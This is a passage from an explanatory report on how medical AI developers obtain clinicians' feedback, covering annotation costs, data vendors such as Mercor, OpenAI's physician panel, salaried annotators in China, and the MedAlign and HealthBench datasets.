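The best-documented figure is for rubrics. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, asked 20 clinicians to judge notes that an AI system had written from recorded visits. For each case, a clinician read the transcript and the patient's background, compared three to five versions of the note, picked the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric of weighted criteria. A language model scored both notes against the rubric three times. The researchers accepted the rubric only if the lowest score for the best note was above the highest score for the worst.

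The clinicians wrote 5,797 draft rubrics in 919 hours over five months, an average of 9.5 minutes each. A little over half passed, so each accepted rubric took 17.7 minutes. Shah, Hines and colleagues put the cost at $29.50, assuming pay of $100 an hour. That is below the average US physician's wage, and at $170 an hour the same rubric would cost $50. They selected 1,646 of the accepted rubrics for their test. If the total time is spread over only those, each took 33.5 minutes and cost $56 at $100 an hour.

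Clinicians said they repeatedly had difficulty separating the scores of the best and worst notes, and one described it as finding "a distinction without meaningful difference". A strict acceptance rule can therefore reject a sound draft rubric because the two notes were about equally good, and the buyer still pays for the time.

### A worked example

The following prices are an illustration, with times and pay chosen from the ranges above. A physician spends 40 minutes reading a patient's record and answering a request about it, and a second physician reviews the answer in 15 minutes. Both earn $170 an hour:

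(40 + 15) / 60 × $170 ≈ $156

If the buyer accepts every example and two thirds of its payment reaches the physicians, each example costs the buyer $156 / (2/3), or about $234. Ten thousand examples would cost about $2.3 million.

Now suppose the physician only has to choose between two responses to a general medical question, with no record to read. This takes two minutes, and a second physician independently makes the same comparison in another two. The work costs about $11 and the buyer pays $17, or $170,000 for 10,000 rankings. Only the time in the formula has changed, but the price has fallen by a factor of almost 14. The $100 that Zhu and Kang assumed for a label falls between these two prices.

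Changing one term at a time in the first case gives a sense of how much each matters:

| Change to the $234 example | Buyer's price |
|---|---|
| Four minutes of work instead of 55 | $17 |
| Twenty hours of work, as for a hard ClinConsensus case | $5,100 |
| Pay of $37 an hour, the lowest platform median | $51 |
| Pay of $180 an hour, the highest platform median | $248 |
| 53% of examples accepted, as with the clinicians' rubrics | $441 |
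| 44% of the price reaches the worker, as Mercor forecasts for 2030 | $354 |
| The buyer hires directly and pays no vendor | $156 |

The time an example takes affects its cost most, and can change it a hundredfold depending on the type of task. The acceptance rate and the vendor's cut can each roughly double the cost. Clinicians' pay has the second-largest effect, and matters more if the buyer can hire abroad. At ClinAlign's rate of $24 an hour, the record-based example would cost $33. But a physician in another country may not know local guidelines or drug names, and sending patients' records abroad raises legal problems.

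Reading each record once and using it for several requests would lower the price. If reading takes 30 of the 40 minutes, five requests about the same patient each need 6 minutes of reading, 10 of writing and 15 of review, and the price per example falls from $234 to $132. MedAlign made almost no use of this, since its 303 written answers drew on 276 patients' records. But five questions about one patient teach a model less about the variety of patients than five questions about five patients. The 15 minutes for review is also optimistic, because a reviewer checking for important omissions has to read much of the record too. If review takes 30 minutes, the price with one request per record rises from $234 to $298.

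### Costs outside the formula

Recruitment is slow when a project does its own hiring. The fact-checking study took four weeks to hire five experts on Upwork, after receiving 117 proposals, screening 19 candidates with a sample task and interviewing seven. The annotation budget was $1,432, enough for at most 65 hours of work at $22 to $35 an hour, so recruitment may well have taken the researchers longer than annotation took the experts.

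Vendors recruit and vet clinicians in return for their share of the price, and a buyer who hires directly to save that share must do this work itself. Mercor requires its US doctors to have board certification and a current, unrestricted licence. It verifies these and checks their background after an application and AI interview of about 20 minutes. It also pays people who refer a successful candidate 20% of that candidate's earnings, up to four times the hourly rate, which is $600 for a doctor earning $150 an hour.

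Training costs rise with the number of people who share the work. ClinAlign's 632 hours were spread over 111 physicians, an average of 5.7 hours each, so one hour of paid training per physician would have added 18% to the cost. For the 20 clinicians who each spent 46 hours writing rubrics, it would have added 2%. Training is much cheaper when fewer clinicians each work more hours, though the examples then reflect fewer people's habits.

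Some vendors avoid paying for this time. The doctors' reviews on Mozibox include complaints that Handshake did not pay for "calibration", which is practice to bring people's judgements into line. A dermatologist interviewed by Yicai left after two weeks of identifying skin conditions from photographs. The doctors had no common standard for how detailed a diagnosis should be and had to reconcile their answers afterwards without pay, so two or three hours of work often earned one hour's wages. Paying for all of those hours would often have cost the company two or three times as much.

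Settling disagreements costs money even in a well-run project. Lyu and colleagues paid for three opinions on every pair of responses because physicians often disagreed, and a quarter of the rubrics needed a second or third round of revision. Companies can reduce this cost by discouraging disagreement. When the dermatologist's former employer reorganised the project, it began training its doctors and told them not to diagnose very uncommon diseases. The dermatologist suspected that the company wanted to avoid the arguments and rework that an unusual diagnosis would cause. The rule also kept some of the experienced doctors' expertise out of the data.

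Using real patient records adds further costs. Fleming and colleagues needed approval from their university's ethics board, privacy training for everyone who handled the data, and computing systems that met US rules for health information. Most of these costs are fixed, so a hypothetical total of $100,000 would add about $330 to each of MedAlign's 303 written answers, but $10 to each if there were 10,000 answers.

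They also restrict who can do the work. Mercor's standard terms state that contractors will not handle confidential information from any client or institution, so its doctors write cases from their own experience. A client that wants doctors to label record data may require them to work on site. Mercor's advertisement *Family Medicine / Primary Care Physician (San Francisco based, Talent Network)* offers $170 to $190 an hour for such a job, about 40% to 55% more than the average US family doctor earns. It is unclear from one advertisement how much of the difference is a premium for working on site, because San Francisco is also an expensive city.

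### Students and nurses

Medical students are a reasonable choice when someone can look up the right answer. MedPAIR used trainees because its questions came from exams meant for medical students, and about 82% of its labellers had passed the first stage of the US licensing exam. At least three trainees worked on each question, and the project ensured that at least one had answered it correctly. Trainees spent almost exactly as long on questions they got wrong as on those they got right, so a buyer could not have caught the errors by looking for hasty work. Fleming and colleagues mention an older collection, labelled by medical students, of 5,696 questions about patients' notes.

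Nurses already do some of this work. An advertisement for a job paid through Mercor asks for a doctor or registered nurse practicing in the US or Canada, and offers both the same terms. For a request about wound care or a handover between shifts, a nurse may be both more expert and cheaper than a doctor. US registered nurses earn a mean wage of $49 an hour, and nurse practitioners earn $66.

Evidence on quality is much weaker than evidence on price. Buyers need a trial in which students, nurses and physicians answer the same requests and independent experts judge the results, but none of these projects was designed to provide one. ClinAlign offers an indirect comparison, because its response pairs came with the preferences of ordinary chatbot users. The physicians agreed with those users 60% to 64% of the time and with one another about 70% of the time. That gap is surprisingly small, and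 it might be smaller still for students and nurses. But the physicians and users were choosing between two responses to a question from a member of the public, where tone and clarity matter a lot, so their agreement is little evidence of who can spot a missed drug interaction in a long record.

Yicai interviewed a former labeller who had a three-year medical diploma but no doctor's licence. He tagged diagnoses, drugs and outcomes in hospital records, taking two or three minutes for a new patient and 20 or more for one with a long history. His daily quota rose from 150 patients to about 300. After three years, he said, the model still recommended only what was already in the guidelines. The quota may have been more to blame than his training, and such tags record what doctors did but not why.

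A buyer can use the formula to decide when a cheaper writer is worth trying. If a nurse on $60 an hour takes over the 40 minutes of reading and writing, and a physician on $170 an hour still does the 15-minute review, the work costs $82.50 and the buyer pays $124 instead of $234. The nurse remains cheaper per accepted answer as long as more than 53% of the nurse's answers pass review, assuming that every physician-written answer would have passed. With a more thorough review of 30 minutes, the threshold rises to 63%. Neither threshold includes the cost of errors that the reviewer misses, and the buyer depends more on the review when the writer is less experienced.

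## Who supplies clinicians' feedback?

An organisation that wants clinicians' feedback can hire freelancers through a vendor, run its own panel of doctors, ask hospital staff, appeal for volunteers, employ annotators full time or learn from the people who use its product. These options differ in more than price. A freelancer rarely sees a real patient's record, for example, while a hospital's own doctors work with records every day. The usual arrangements are:

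| Source | Who recruits and pays | Who keeps the result | What the clinician sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | The vendor, with the client's money | The client, and sometimes the vendor | Invented or remembered cases; models' responses |
| Developer's panel | The developer | The developer | Sample conversations and responses |
| Hospital staff | The hospital | The hospital | Real patients' records |
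| Volunteers | A research group, for little or no money | Often the public | Their own questions and models' answers |
| Salaried annotators | An AI company or its subcontractor | The company | Records, photographs or users' chats |
| Users | Nobody | Depends on the product's terms | Whatever they asked about |

### Data vendors

Mercor, Scale AI, Surge AI, Turing and Handshake all recruit professionals and sell their work to AI developers. Turing's *Medical Experts* advertises remote contract work for US doctors. Mercor keeps one listing open for the whole medical field and invites suitable people when a project begins, which may be within a week or after several months. Its advertisements describe three main tasks for clinicians. They may write a case from their own practice, with a reference answer for grading a model. They may also grade a model's reasoning, such as whether a guideline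 applies to the patient, or point out advice that is sound in a textbook but wrong for a patient who has other illnesses or whose clinic can't provide the treatment.

Mercor bans confidential information, but a case from a doctor's own practice starts with a real patient, whose details are confidential. Doctors can meet both conditions only by writing from memory and changing or leaving out whatever could identify the patient. The advertisement does not explain how, so doctors have to follow whatever instructions a project provides or use their own judgement. Either way, the case will be much tidier than a real record, because the doctor has already decided which facts matter. The model never has to find them among years of repetitive and sometimes contradictory notes.

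Contractors don't always know who they are working for. Mercor promises that each project's listing will name the client, but an older Mercor advertisement for doctors mentions only "a leading AI lab". 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, follows an unemployed American writer it calls Katya, a pseudonym, whose managers at Mercor referred only to "the client". She had to agree to a background check and monitoring software. Several hundred people on her project were writing prompts, ideal answers and detailed criteria, and each task took hours. The project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled. Katya is not a clinician, but Mercor's terms for clinicians also allow the company to end projects early.

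Some clinicians may be willing to help one company but not another, or may want to know whether their work will produce a test, a chatbot for patients or a tool for insurers. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is seeking customers there, including Chinese model developers.

The client normally receives the finished examples, and Mercor's advertisements offer clinicians no say in how these are later used. Mercor also uses some contractors' work itself. Its AI Productivity Index, a test covering medicine, law, consulting and investment banking, uses tasks and rubrics that its contractors helped to write (Angelo, 2026, *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills’*). Mercor also advertises off-the-shelf data on its website, so some examples may go to several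 buyers.

It is hard to tell how many clinicians do this work. According to Angelo, Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the US. Its website listed average pay of $86 an hour and total payments of about $2 million a day, which would cover about 23,000 hours a day, or between five and six hours a week per contractor. Foody now describes a network of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. Mercor's revenue in June 2026 implies payments to contractors of about $1.3 billion a year, or roughly $270 for each of the five million, so most of them must have had little or no paid work. None of these figures separates clinicians from lawyers, writers and people who rate videos.

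### Developers' own physician panels

OpenAI has described its physician panel in more detail than most vendors describe their workforce. OpenAI's *Introducing OpenAI for Healthcare* (January 2026) reported that more than 260 licensed physicians practising in 60 countries had reviewed over 600,000 model responses in two years. By June, according to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), the number of responses reviewed had passed 700,000. The panel still had more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, covering 49 languages and 26 specialties. Later announcements mention "hundreds" of physicians but the same number of countries, so there is no clear sign that the panel has grown since January.

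An extra 100,000 reviews in just over five months, shared equally among 260 physicians, comes to about 17 a week each. A doctor with a full-time job could manage that, which may be one reason hospital doctors take part. Becker's *The health system-affiliated physicians advising OpenAI* lists physicians who worked on HealthBench, including some from Stanford, Mass General Brigham and the University of Pittsburgh's hospital system.

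The physicians judge whether a response is accurate, clear, complete and suitably cautious. They also describe what a better response would do and write rubrics. They appear to work mostly on examples that resemble what patients and clinicians ask. OpenAI made HealthBench public, but it does not mention publishing the 700,000 reviews in its announcements.

At first the best-known product of this work was a test. HealthBench Professional left open whether clinicians' judgements were also used to shape models, but OpenAI has since stated that the panel's feedback "directly informed model training". It has not explained how the feedback was used. A physician's comment might become a rubric that scores thousands of responses during reinforcement learning, or it might lead an engineer to change something.

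The panel's physicians also help to decide whether the training has worked. OpenAI asked physicians to answer sample health questions with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel compared these answers with several models' responses, in 3,500 reviews, and rated GPT-5.5 Instant above older models and the physicians. The judges had not written the answers, but they or colleagues on the same panel may have spent two years training the models on their preferences. The result would be more convincing if the judges had taken no part in the training, as in OpenAI's earlier test of InstructGPT.

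Ant Group's ClinAlign paper reports the hours worked by its 111 physicians and their hourly pay, neither of which appears in OpenAI's announcements about its panel.

### Hospital staff

Hospital staff can work from real records because they already use them to treat patients. In MedAlign, clinicians wrote requests about records from their own university's hospital.

More recently, UCSF Health, a hospital system in San Francisco, has been testing a link between ChatGPT and Epic, a widely used EHR system. In OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), UCSF Health's chief executive says that frontline teams are checking how well the link works in practice and helping decide where it is most useful. The hospital pays these teams and controls the records. OpenAI states that it does not train models on content from ChatGPT for Healthcare,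 its product for hospitals. OpenAI can still learn from the staff's advice, but a nurse's correction to a summary should not become training data for the next GPT.

The same announcement reports an evaluation in which physicians rated responses on 27 uses of patient records, such as medication reviews and handover summaries. They gave 4,363 ratings in all and rated 99.1% of responses safe, so they must have withheld that rating roughly 40 times. Those 40 ratings would probably be more useful as training examples than the other 4,300, if the physicians wrote down what was wrong.

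A hospital could save its clinicians' corrections and use them to tune an open model, much as Shah and colleagues proposed. It would own the examples and pay no vendor. But its clinicians would have to do the work in their own time or in time they would otherwise spend seeing patients, and the model would learn one hospital's habits, including its abbreviations and poor practices.

### Volunteers and crowdsourcing

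Research groups that can't afford vendors' prices often ask clinicians for help. The group behind Meditron, a family of open medical models developed mainly at the Swiss university EPFL, has invited clinicians to ask models their own questions online and rate the answers. AfriMed-QA, a pan-African project, collected about 15,000 medical questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 countries and released them publicly.

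Open calls of this kind can reach people whom a US vendor would turn away for lack of an American licence. They also let clinicians choose the questions, which therefore reflect what contributors find interesting or difficult. That is useful for a test, but less so for a training set that needs thousands of routine discharge summaries, which few people will write without pay. A drawback of public release is that any developer can train on the questions, after which a model's score on them no longer shows how well it would answer new ones.

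### Salaried annotators in China

Some Chinese companies employ medical staff full time to label data or judge responses. Yicai interviewed three former workers, all identified by pseudonyms, who had very different experiences.

Zhong Sheng, the labeller without a doctor's licence, worked for a company that supplied software to 300 or 400 hospitals. Colleagues stationed at the hospitals uploaded records, and Zhong's team tagged them for a model meant to suggest treatments. A new patient's record needed 10 to 20 tags, and a long history needed more than 60. At first the base salary was 10,000 yuan (about $1,500) a month, plus bonuses for output. Zhong earned over 20,000, and colleagues who worked through the night made as much as 50,000. As competition between medical models grew, Zhong's pay fell by more than half while the daily quota doubled to about 300 patients. At two and a half minutes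 for each new patient, that quota would have taken twelve and a half hours a day even if every patient had been new.

Zhou Yan, who had trained in neurosurgery, scored conversations between a large internet company's health assistant and its users, many of whom had uploaded photographs or test results. Two people separately scored each conversation for accuracy, wording, handling of risk and the user's experience. They then had to agree on a score, which a team leader checked. An acceptable response scored zero, with better responses scoring above zero and worse ones below. If a user sent a picture of a serious injury, "go to hospital at once" scored zero. A better response also explained first aid and reassured the user.

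The engineers received the scorers' written suggestions for improvement, and Zhou noticed the assistant getting better within weeks, while Zhong saw almost no progress in three years on a different product. The two products had different developers and purposes, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. But engineers probably find a written criticism more useful than a tag naming the drug a patient took.

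Zhou's team also had an unwritten rule against giving full marks too readily. The leader sent back work with too many full marks, so the scorers looked for faults even in excellent responses. Zhou explained that if every pupil scored 100, nobody would need the teacher. The scorers deliberately made the model appear to improve steadily without ever becoming good enough.

How much harm this rule does depends on how the scorers apply it. If they take one point off every excellent response, the order of the responses stays the same, and a reward model can still learn from it. But if they invent a fault in an excellent response and score a merely good one honestly, the two may tie, and the engineers will try to fix a fault that doesn't exist. The rule also makes scores useless for deciding when a model is ready for patients. This account comes from one former employee and describes one team, but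 any company that pays people to find faults gives them an incentive to keep finding them.

The third interviewee, Lin Jing, is the dermatologist who worked part time making diagnoses from photographs that came with no age, history or other information. In a clinic, with so little information, Lin would list every reasonable possibility, including rare diseases. The company told the doctors to avoid rare diagnoses, which made their answers more alike. Their agreement, which would usually count as a sign of good data, therefore came partly from the company's instruction.

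### Users of medical products

Doctors and patients who use an AI product produce feedback whenever they rate, correct or ignore a response. Developers get this feedback almost free and in huge quantities. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health.

Whether OpenAI may train on these conversations depends on how the information entered them. Since July 2026, US users have been able to connect medical records and data from Apple's health app. OpenAI promises not to train its foundation models on the connected information or on conversations that use it, whatever the user's settings. For other conversations, the user's training setting applies. A patient who connects a hospital account is therefore better protected than one who types the same blood result into a normal chat with training switched on. The training setting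 also applies when a doctor describes a patient in a personal ChatGPT account, while the ban on training covers a colleague using the hospital's version.

OpenAI still uses live conversations to measure its models. It runs automatic monitors over health messages to estimate how often responses contain factual problems, and reported that the rate of flagged responses fell by 71% in two months. Developers can use the flags to decide where to look, but a model, rather than a clinician, is judging the responses.

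Users' conversations also go to paid annotators, who judge them in place of the users. The material in Zhou's spreadsheets came from real users of the health assistant, and Katya's second job at Mercor was to judge what seemed to be real chats, many from people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

Doctors' reactions are harder to interpret. Zhong heard from colleagues at the hospitals that some senior doctors closed the pop-up suggestions without reading them and complained that the software slowed their computers. A developer who counted each closed window as a rejection would therefore learn very little about whether the suggestions were medically sound.

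### Who is missing

This work requires spare hours, often at short notice. Mercor's older advertisement asked doctors for at least 20 hours a week for six weeks, which would be nearly impossible alongside a full-time hospital job. Katya's second offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting. Of the three people Yicai interviewed, two had left clinical work before they became annotators. Vendors are therefore likely to attract more clinicians who work part time, are between jobs or want to leave medicine, and fewer busy mid-career clinicians.

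The older advertisement was also open only to doctors with two years of US practice in primary care, internal medicine, mental health or a few hospital specialties, and it did not list surgeons or radiologists. Mercor's current listing is much broader and includes surgery, nursing, pharmacy, dentistry and laboratory work. OpenAI describes its panel as made up of physicians, but Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians, a free AI tool for physicians* reports that the product is also open to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and pharmacists. Unless OpenAI consults these groups separately, physicians are deciding what counts as a good answer for them.

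A panel of physicians can span many countries and specialties but cover few combinations of the two. OpenAI's 260 physicians come from 60 countries and 26 specialties, which make 1,560 combinations, so at least five in six combinations have no physician. The panel may include a Kenyan paediatrician but no Kenyan kidney specialist. Tests can also have thin coverage. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a test of work with health records that has 100 cases across 21 specialties, an average of fewer than five each.

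A simple calculation shows how an unbalanced group could affect a model. Suppose raters compare two responses about high blood pressure, one based on US guidelines and the other suited to a country where fewer drugs are available. If 80% of the raters are American, like Mercor's contractors, and everyone prefers the advice they know, the reward model fits their choices best when it scores the US response higher by

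ln(0.8 / 0.2) ≈ 1.4 points.

Reinforcement learning then pushes the model towards giving everybody the US response, rather than giving the other answer a fifth of the time. Adding the patient's country to the prompt would help only if people who know that country judge the responses.

There is little direct evidence of how large such effects are. OpenAI's announcements report results for all its physicians together, not by country or specialty. In its June comparison, physicians' own answers failed to fit the local health system more often than GPT-5.5 Instant's did, which suggests that a medical degree alone does not make someone a good judge of advice for another country. Even Lin's colleagues, all doctors on one project in one country, named diseases differently, some using the latest international classification and others everyday words. The choice of annotators clearly can change the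 data. The ClinAlign result suggests that this choice may matter less, since its physicians agreed with one another only slightly more often than with ordinary users.

A model can also be useful when most of its feedback isn't local. OpenAI's *How Dr. Rebecca Soskin Hicks is helping patients navigate care between visits* (2026), a profile of the paediatrician who leads the panel, mentions a study she co-wrote of an AI assistant in 15 Nairobi clinics. Over 39,849 visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The study did not test whether more feedback from Kenyan clinicians would have improved the assistant further. To test that, researchers would need to tune two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with local clinicians' judgements and one with foreign clinicians', and have local clinicians compare the results blind.

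### The risks of depending on vendors

In March 2026 hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a free software library that many companies use to connect their applications to AI models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that a group called TeamPCP had planted code in the library to steal login details. Another group, Lapsus$, claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records, and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

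Mercor confirmed the attack within days but took longer to identify whose data had been taken. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter to its experts dated 25 June, states that an intruder had access to some of its systems from 24 to 30 March and downloaded personal information, and it offers two years of free credit monitoring. Bindley (2026), writing in the Wall Street Journal, counted at least seven class actions by late April. The alleged losses included recorded job interviews, screenshots of workers' computers and facial biometric data, which can't be changed like a password. One suit described by The Next Web (2026) alleges that more than 40,000 people were affected.

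Clients also worried about their own secrets, since a vendor's files can reveal what a developer is trying to teach its next model. TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported in early April that Meta had paused its work with Mercor. According to GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill*, contractors on Meta's projects reportedly could not log hours during the pause, and managers in at least one project told them only that its scope was under review. By July, Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, described Meta as a customer Mercor had lost because of the breach. The damage to the business was limited, though, as Mercor's revenue kept rising and its valuation doubled in November.

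None of these reports mentions patients' records. Mercor's rule against confidential information may have helped by keeping such records out of its systems. A hospital that sent real charts to a vendor would have much more to lose from a similar attack. Even a small developer that relied on one vendor could have its project stopped by another client's dispute or a fault in third-party software.

Vendors also face lawsuits over whether their workers are independent contractors. A suit filed in Texas in May alleges that Mercor misclassified more than 30,000 people to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). Mercor has asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, which is private and would usually prevent workers from suing as a group (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Scale AI agreed to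 pay $12.5 million to settle similar claims in California (the law firm King & Siegel, *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*), but the settlement doesn't decide whether the workers were independent contractors.

These disputes depend largely on how much control the company has. Mercor advertises remote work on the contractor's own schedule, which suggests independence, but monitoring software and supervisors' detailed instructions look more like employment. The outcome matters less to a hospital doctor who does a few hours on the side and gets insurance and a pension from the main job than to someone who depends on the work. It could also affect prices, because US employers pay up to 7.65% of wages in social security and Medicare taxes, which would add about $12 to the $156 of physicians' work in the earlier example. Health insurance, paid leave and pay for training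 time could add considerably more.

### Training a replacement

Many of these workers suspect they are helping to make themselves unnecessary. Katya had lost her writing work to ChatGPT before Mercor hired her to improve such models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) calls the work both a bonanza and bleak. Yicai begins its article with a Chinese proverb about a master who starves after teaching his apprentice.

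Lin has already lost income to AI. Around 2021, Lin saw 50 or 60 patients a day online and could earn more than 20,000 yuan a month doing so. Since then, the large platforms have introduced AI health assistants that answer most questions first and pass on only the people who seem to need a doctor, and online consultations have steadily declined. Zhou expected models to master general medicine and move on to specialist knowledge, and people who could teach only the basics would then no longer be needed. Zhou didn't see this as a reason to stay away, and took a one-third pay cut to join a smaller company and help design its medical AI from the start.

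One doctor's refusal to take part will hardly slow the collection of feedback. About 260 physicians reviewed 700,000 responses for OpenAI, and there are millions of doctors in the world. Only a refusal by much of the profession would make a difference, and vendors could respond by raising pay or recruiting elsewhere. A doctor who takes part may have far more influence, especially in a specialty or country with few other reviewers. If the only kidney specialist who knows a country's hospitals declines, the model may still advise patients there, and nobody will point out that the treatment it recommends is unavailable.

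That is a good reason for the profession to want its members involved, but not for every doctor to accept the terms on offer. Shah and colleagues wanted clinicians to decide what models should learn. Contractors have very little say in that when they don't know the client, can't see the finished model and have to avoid rare diagnoses. Hospital projects and public datasets give clinicians more control but usually pay less.

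## How can feedback be collected from working clinicians?

A clinician can write a request for an AI system without seeing any patient's data, but answering it may require reading a record as long as a short novel. Ways of collecting feedback differ mainly in who has to read the record. Some use general medical questions, which don't require a record, and others ask for a quick rating from a clinician who already has the record open.

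| What the clinician does | What the clinician must see | Time per item | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an instruction | An online form | A few minutes | A request without an answer |
| Answers an instruction about a patient | The patient's record | 30 minutes or more | A demonstration |
| Compares two answers to a general question | The question and both answers | 2 minutes | A preference |
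| Writes a rubric | A conversation or visit, often with sample responses | 10 minutes for a draft | Criteria for scoring many responses |
| Clicks a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon | A response the clinician asked for during work | Seconds | Approval or disapproval |

The times for writing an instruction and clicking an icon are guesses.

### Writing requests without opening a record

Fleming and colleagues built MedAlign at Stanford in 2023 by collecting requests and answers in separate steps. In earlier projects, clinicians read a patient's record and wrote questions about it, so only people with permission to see the data could contribute. Another project used a program to fill in question templates. This produced 73,111 questions about 303 patients, but later researchers criticised the questions' quality and variety.

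The Stanford group recruited clinicians at its own medical centre by email and gave them an online form. They had to picture a typical case from their practice and write an instruction for an imaginary AI assistant that would make their work easier, faster and less stressful. They also described the kind of patient and situation they had in mind, such as deciding whether to use contrast in a CT scan.

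Fifteen clinicians from seven specialties took part. One wrote 278 instructions and another wrote only one. Clinicians in internal medicine, radiology and neurology wrote 92% of the instructions, while those in surgery wrote 12 and those in primary care wrote three.

| Stage | Instructions left |
|---|---|
| Clinicians submit instructions | 1,314 |
| Researchers remove near-duplicates | 983 |
| Researchers keep those marked as applicable to patients generally | 407 |
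| A text search finds a relevant record, and a clinician writes an answer | 303 |

The search used BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives more weight to rare words. Each query combined the instruction with the clinician's description of the patient and situation. The search ran over the records of 77,200 patients and returned the five best matches. The researchers then checked by hand whether these suited the instruction.

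Most of the unanswered instructions were not included in this search. The group tried to match only the 407 general instructions and left out 576 that applied to particular kinds of patient. A good search would probably have helped most with those 576, because a randomly chosen patient would rarely fit them.

For 303 of the 407 instructions, or 74%, at least one of the five records was relevant. Only 38% of randomly chosen records were. Fleming and colleagues describe their method as at least twice as good as random pairing, but they gave the search five attempts and the random method one. The search's first result was relevant 59% of the time, so on equal terms it was about one and a half times as good. If each random pick had an independent 38% chance of being relevant, five picks would include a relevant record

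1 − (1 − 0.38)^5 ≈ 91%

of the time, which is better than the search managed. The true figure must be lower, since some instructions suit almost every patient and others almost none, but the group did not measure it.

Each instruction was answered by a clinician other than its writer, from the same specialty where possible. The clinician first checked that the request made sense for the patient and that the record contained enough information. The answer had to be brief and written as if at the time of the record's latest entry. With this procedure, most contributors don't see patients' data, but the person answering has to guess what the writer wanted, as InstructGPT's labellers did with customers' prompts.

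About two thirds of the 983 instructions (667) were requests to find or summarise information in the record. Another 136 concerned care planning, 70 were for a calculation or risk score, 33 were for help with a diagnosis and two were for a translation. The remaining 75 included questions such as which patients to prioritise for discharge. The 303 answered instructions are less varied, with 223 requests to find or summarise information and only four about diagnosis, which is too few to be much use for training or testing.

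### Models' results on MedAlign

MedAlign's records average about 78,000 tokens per patient, according to *Inhibitory Attention for Clinical Long-Context Reasoning* (2026). Most models in 2023 could not process that much text at once. Fewer than one record in five fitted into the 32,768 tokens that the largest version of GPT-4 accepted, and none fitted into the 2,048 tokens of the smaller open models. Fleming and colleagues therefore cut each record to its most recent part. They also gave GPT-4 the whole record in chunks, from oldest to newest, and prompted it to revise its answer after each one.

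Nine clinicians judged the responses without knowing which model had written them. They marked a response as incorrect if it was clinically inappropriate, contained an error that would change the clinical interpretation, or did not address the instruction.

| Model in 2023 | Text it could read | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, in chunks | Whole record | 35.0% |
| GPT-4 | 32,768 tokens | 39.9% |
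| GPT-4, restricted | 2,048 tokens | 48.2% |
| Vicuña-13B | 2,048 tokens | 65.0% |
| Vicuña-7B | 2,048 tokens | 66.7% |
| MPT-7B-Instruct | 2,048 tokens | 68.3% |

GPT-4 clearly did better when it read more of the record. The chunked version made fewer errors than the ordinary one, but clinicians ranked it slightly lower on average. The same clinicians can therefore favour one model when they rank answers and another when they mark them correct or incorrect.

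These scores are now out of date. *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure* (Basu, 2026) tested three newer models on 301 MedAlign questions. On questions that asked for a single fact, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 30.6% correctly, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 both answered 37.8%. On questions that required combining at least four parts of the record, the scores fell to 17.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 14.7% for GPT-4o and 23.5% for GPT-5.4.

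These results don't show that models have become worse since 2023, because the two tests differed. Basu gave the models only 8,000 characters of each record, or roughly 2,000 tokens, about 2.5% of the average length. A check of the shortened records suggested that 79% of the single-fact questions and over 90% of the harder ones were still answerable, which is surprisingly high for such a small extract. The grading also differed. In Basu, a small OpenAI model compared each response with the clinician's answer, and in a sample of 100 it agreed almost perfectly with a physician who applied a strict standard. The Stanford clinicians may have graded more leniently.

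PhysicianBench measures current ability better because the model works inside a record system and retrieves the information each task requires. In *InclusionMed*'s November 2026 results, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best, passing every checkpoint in 62 of 100 tasks.

Fleming and colleagues also looked for a cheaper way to rank responses. They compared clinicians' rankings with those of automatic metrics, which mostly score a response by its similarity to a reference answer. Their measure was Kendall's tau:

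τ = (pairs ranked in the same order − pairs ranked in the opposite order) / all pairs

A tau of 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Two clinicians' rankings had an average tau of 0.44. COMET, a metric originally designed for machine translation, reached 0.37 with clinicians, and BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words, reached 0.34. If there are no ties, these values mean that two clinicians agreed on the order of 72% of pairs, and COMET and a clinician agreed on about 68%. Several other metrics did little better than chance. COMET's scores separated GPT-4 from the much weaker open models but did not reliably rank the versions of GPT-4, and developers improving a model usually have to compare versions that are about equally good.

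*Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction* (2026) notes that Stanford released MedAlign only for testing, under a data use agreement. Other groups can't train on MedAlign, but they can copy its method to collect their own training examples.

### Writing rubrics for conversations

OpenAI's HealthBench, from 2025, uses conversations instead of patients' records. Physicians read a conversation that ends with a user's message and write criteria for a good reply. OpenAI generated some of the conversations with language models and got others from people who were trying to expose weaknesses. The 5,000 conversations cover 49 languages, according to TechRound. Each criterion is worth up to 10 points, or carries a penalty if it describes something harmful, and OpenAI uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria a reply meets. The work averages 19 conversations and 185 criteria for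 each of the 262 physicians.

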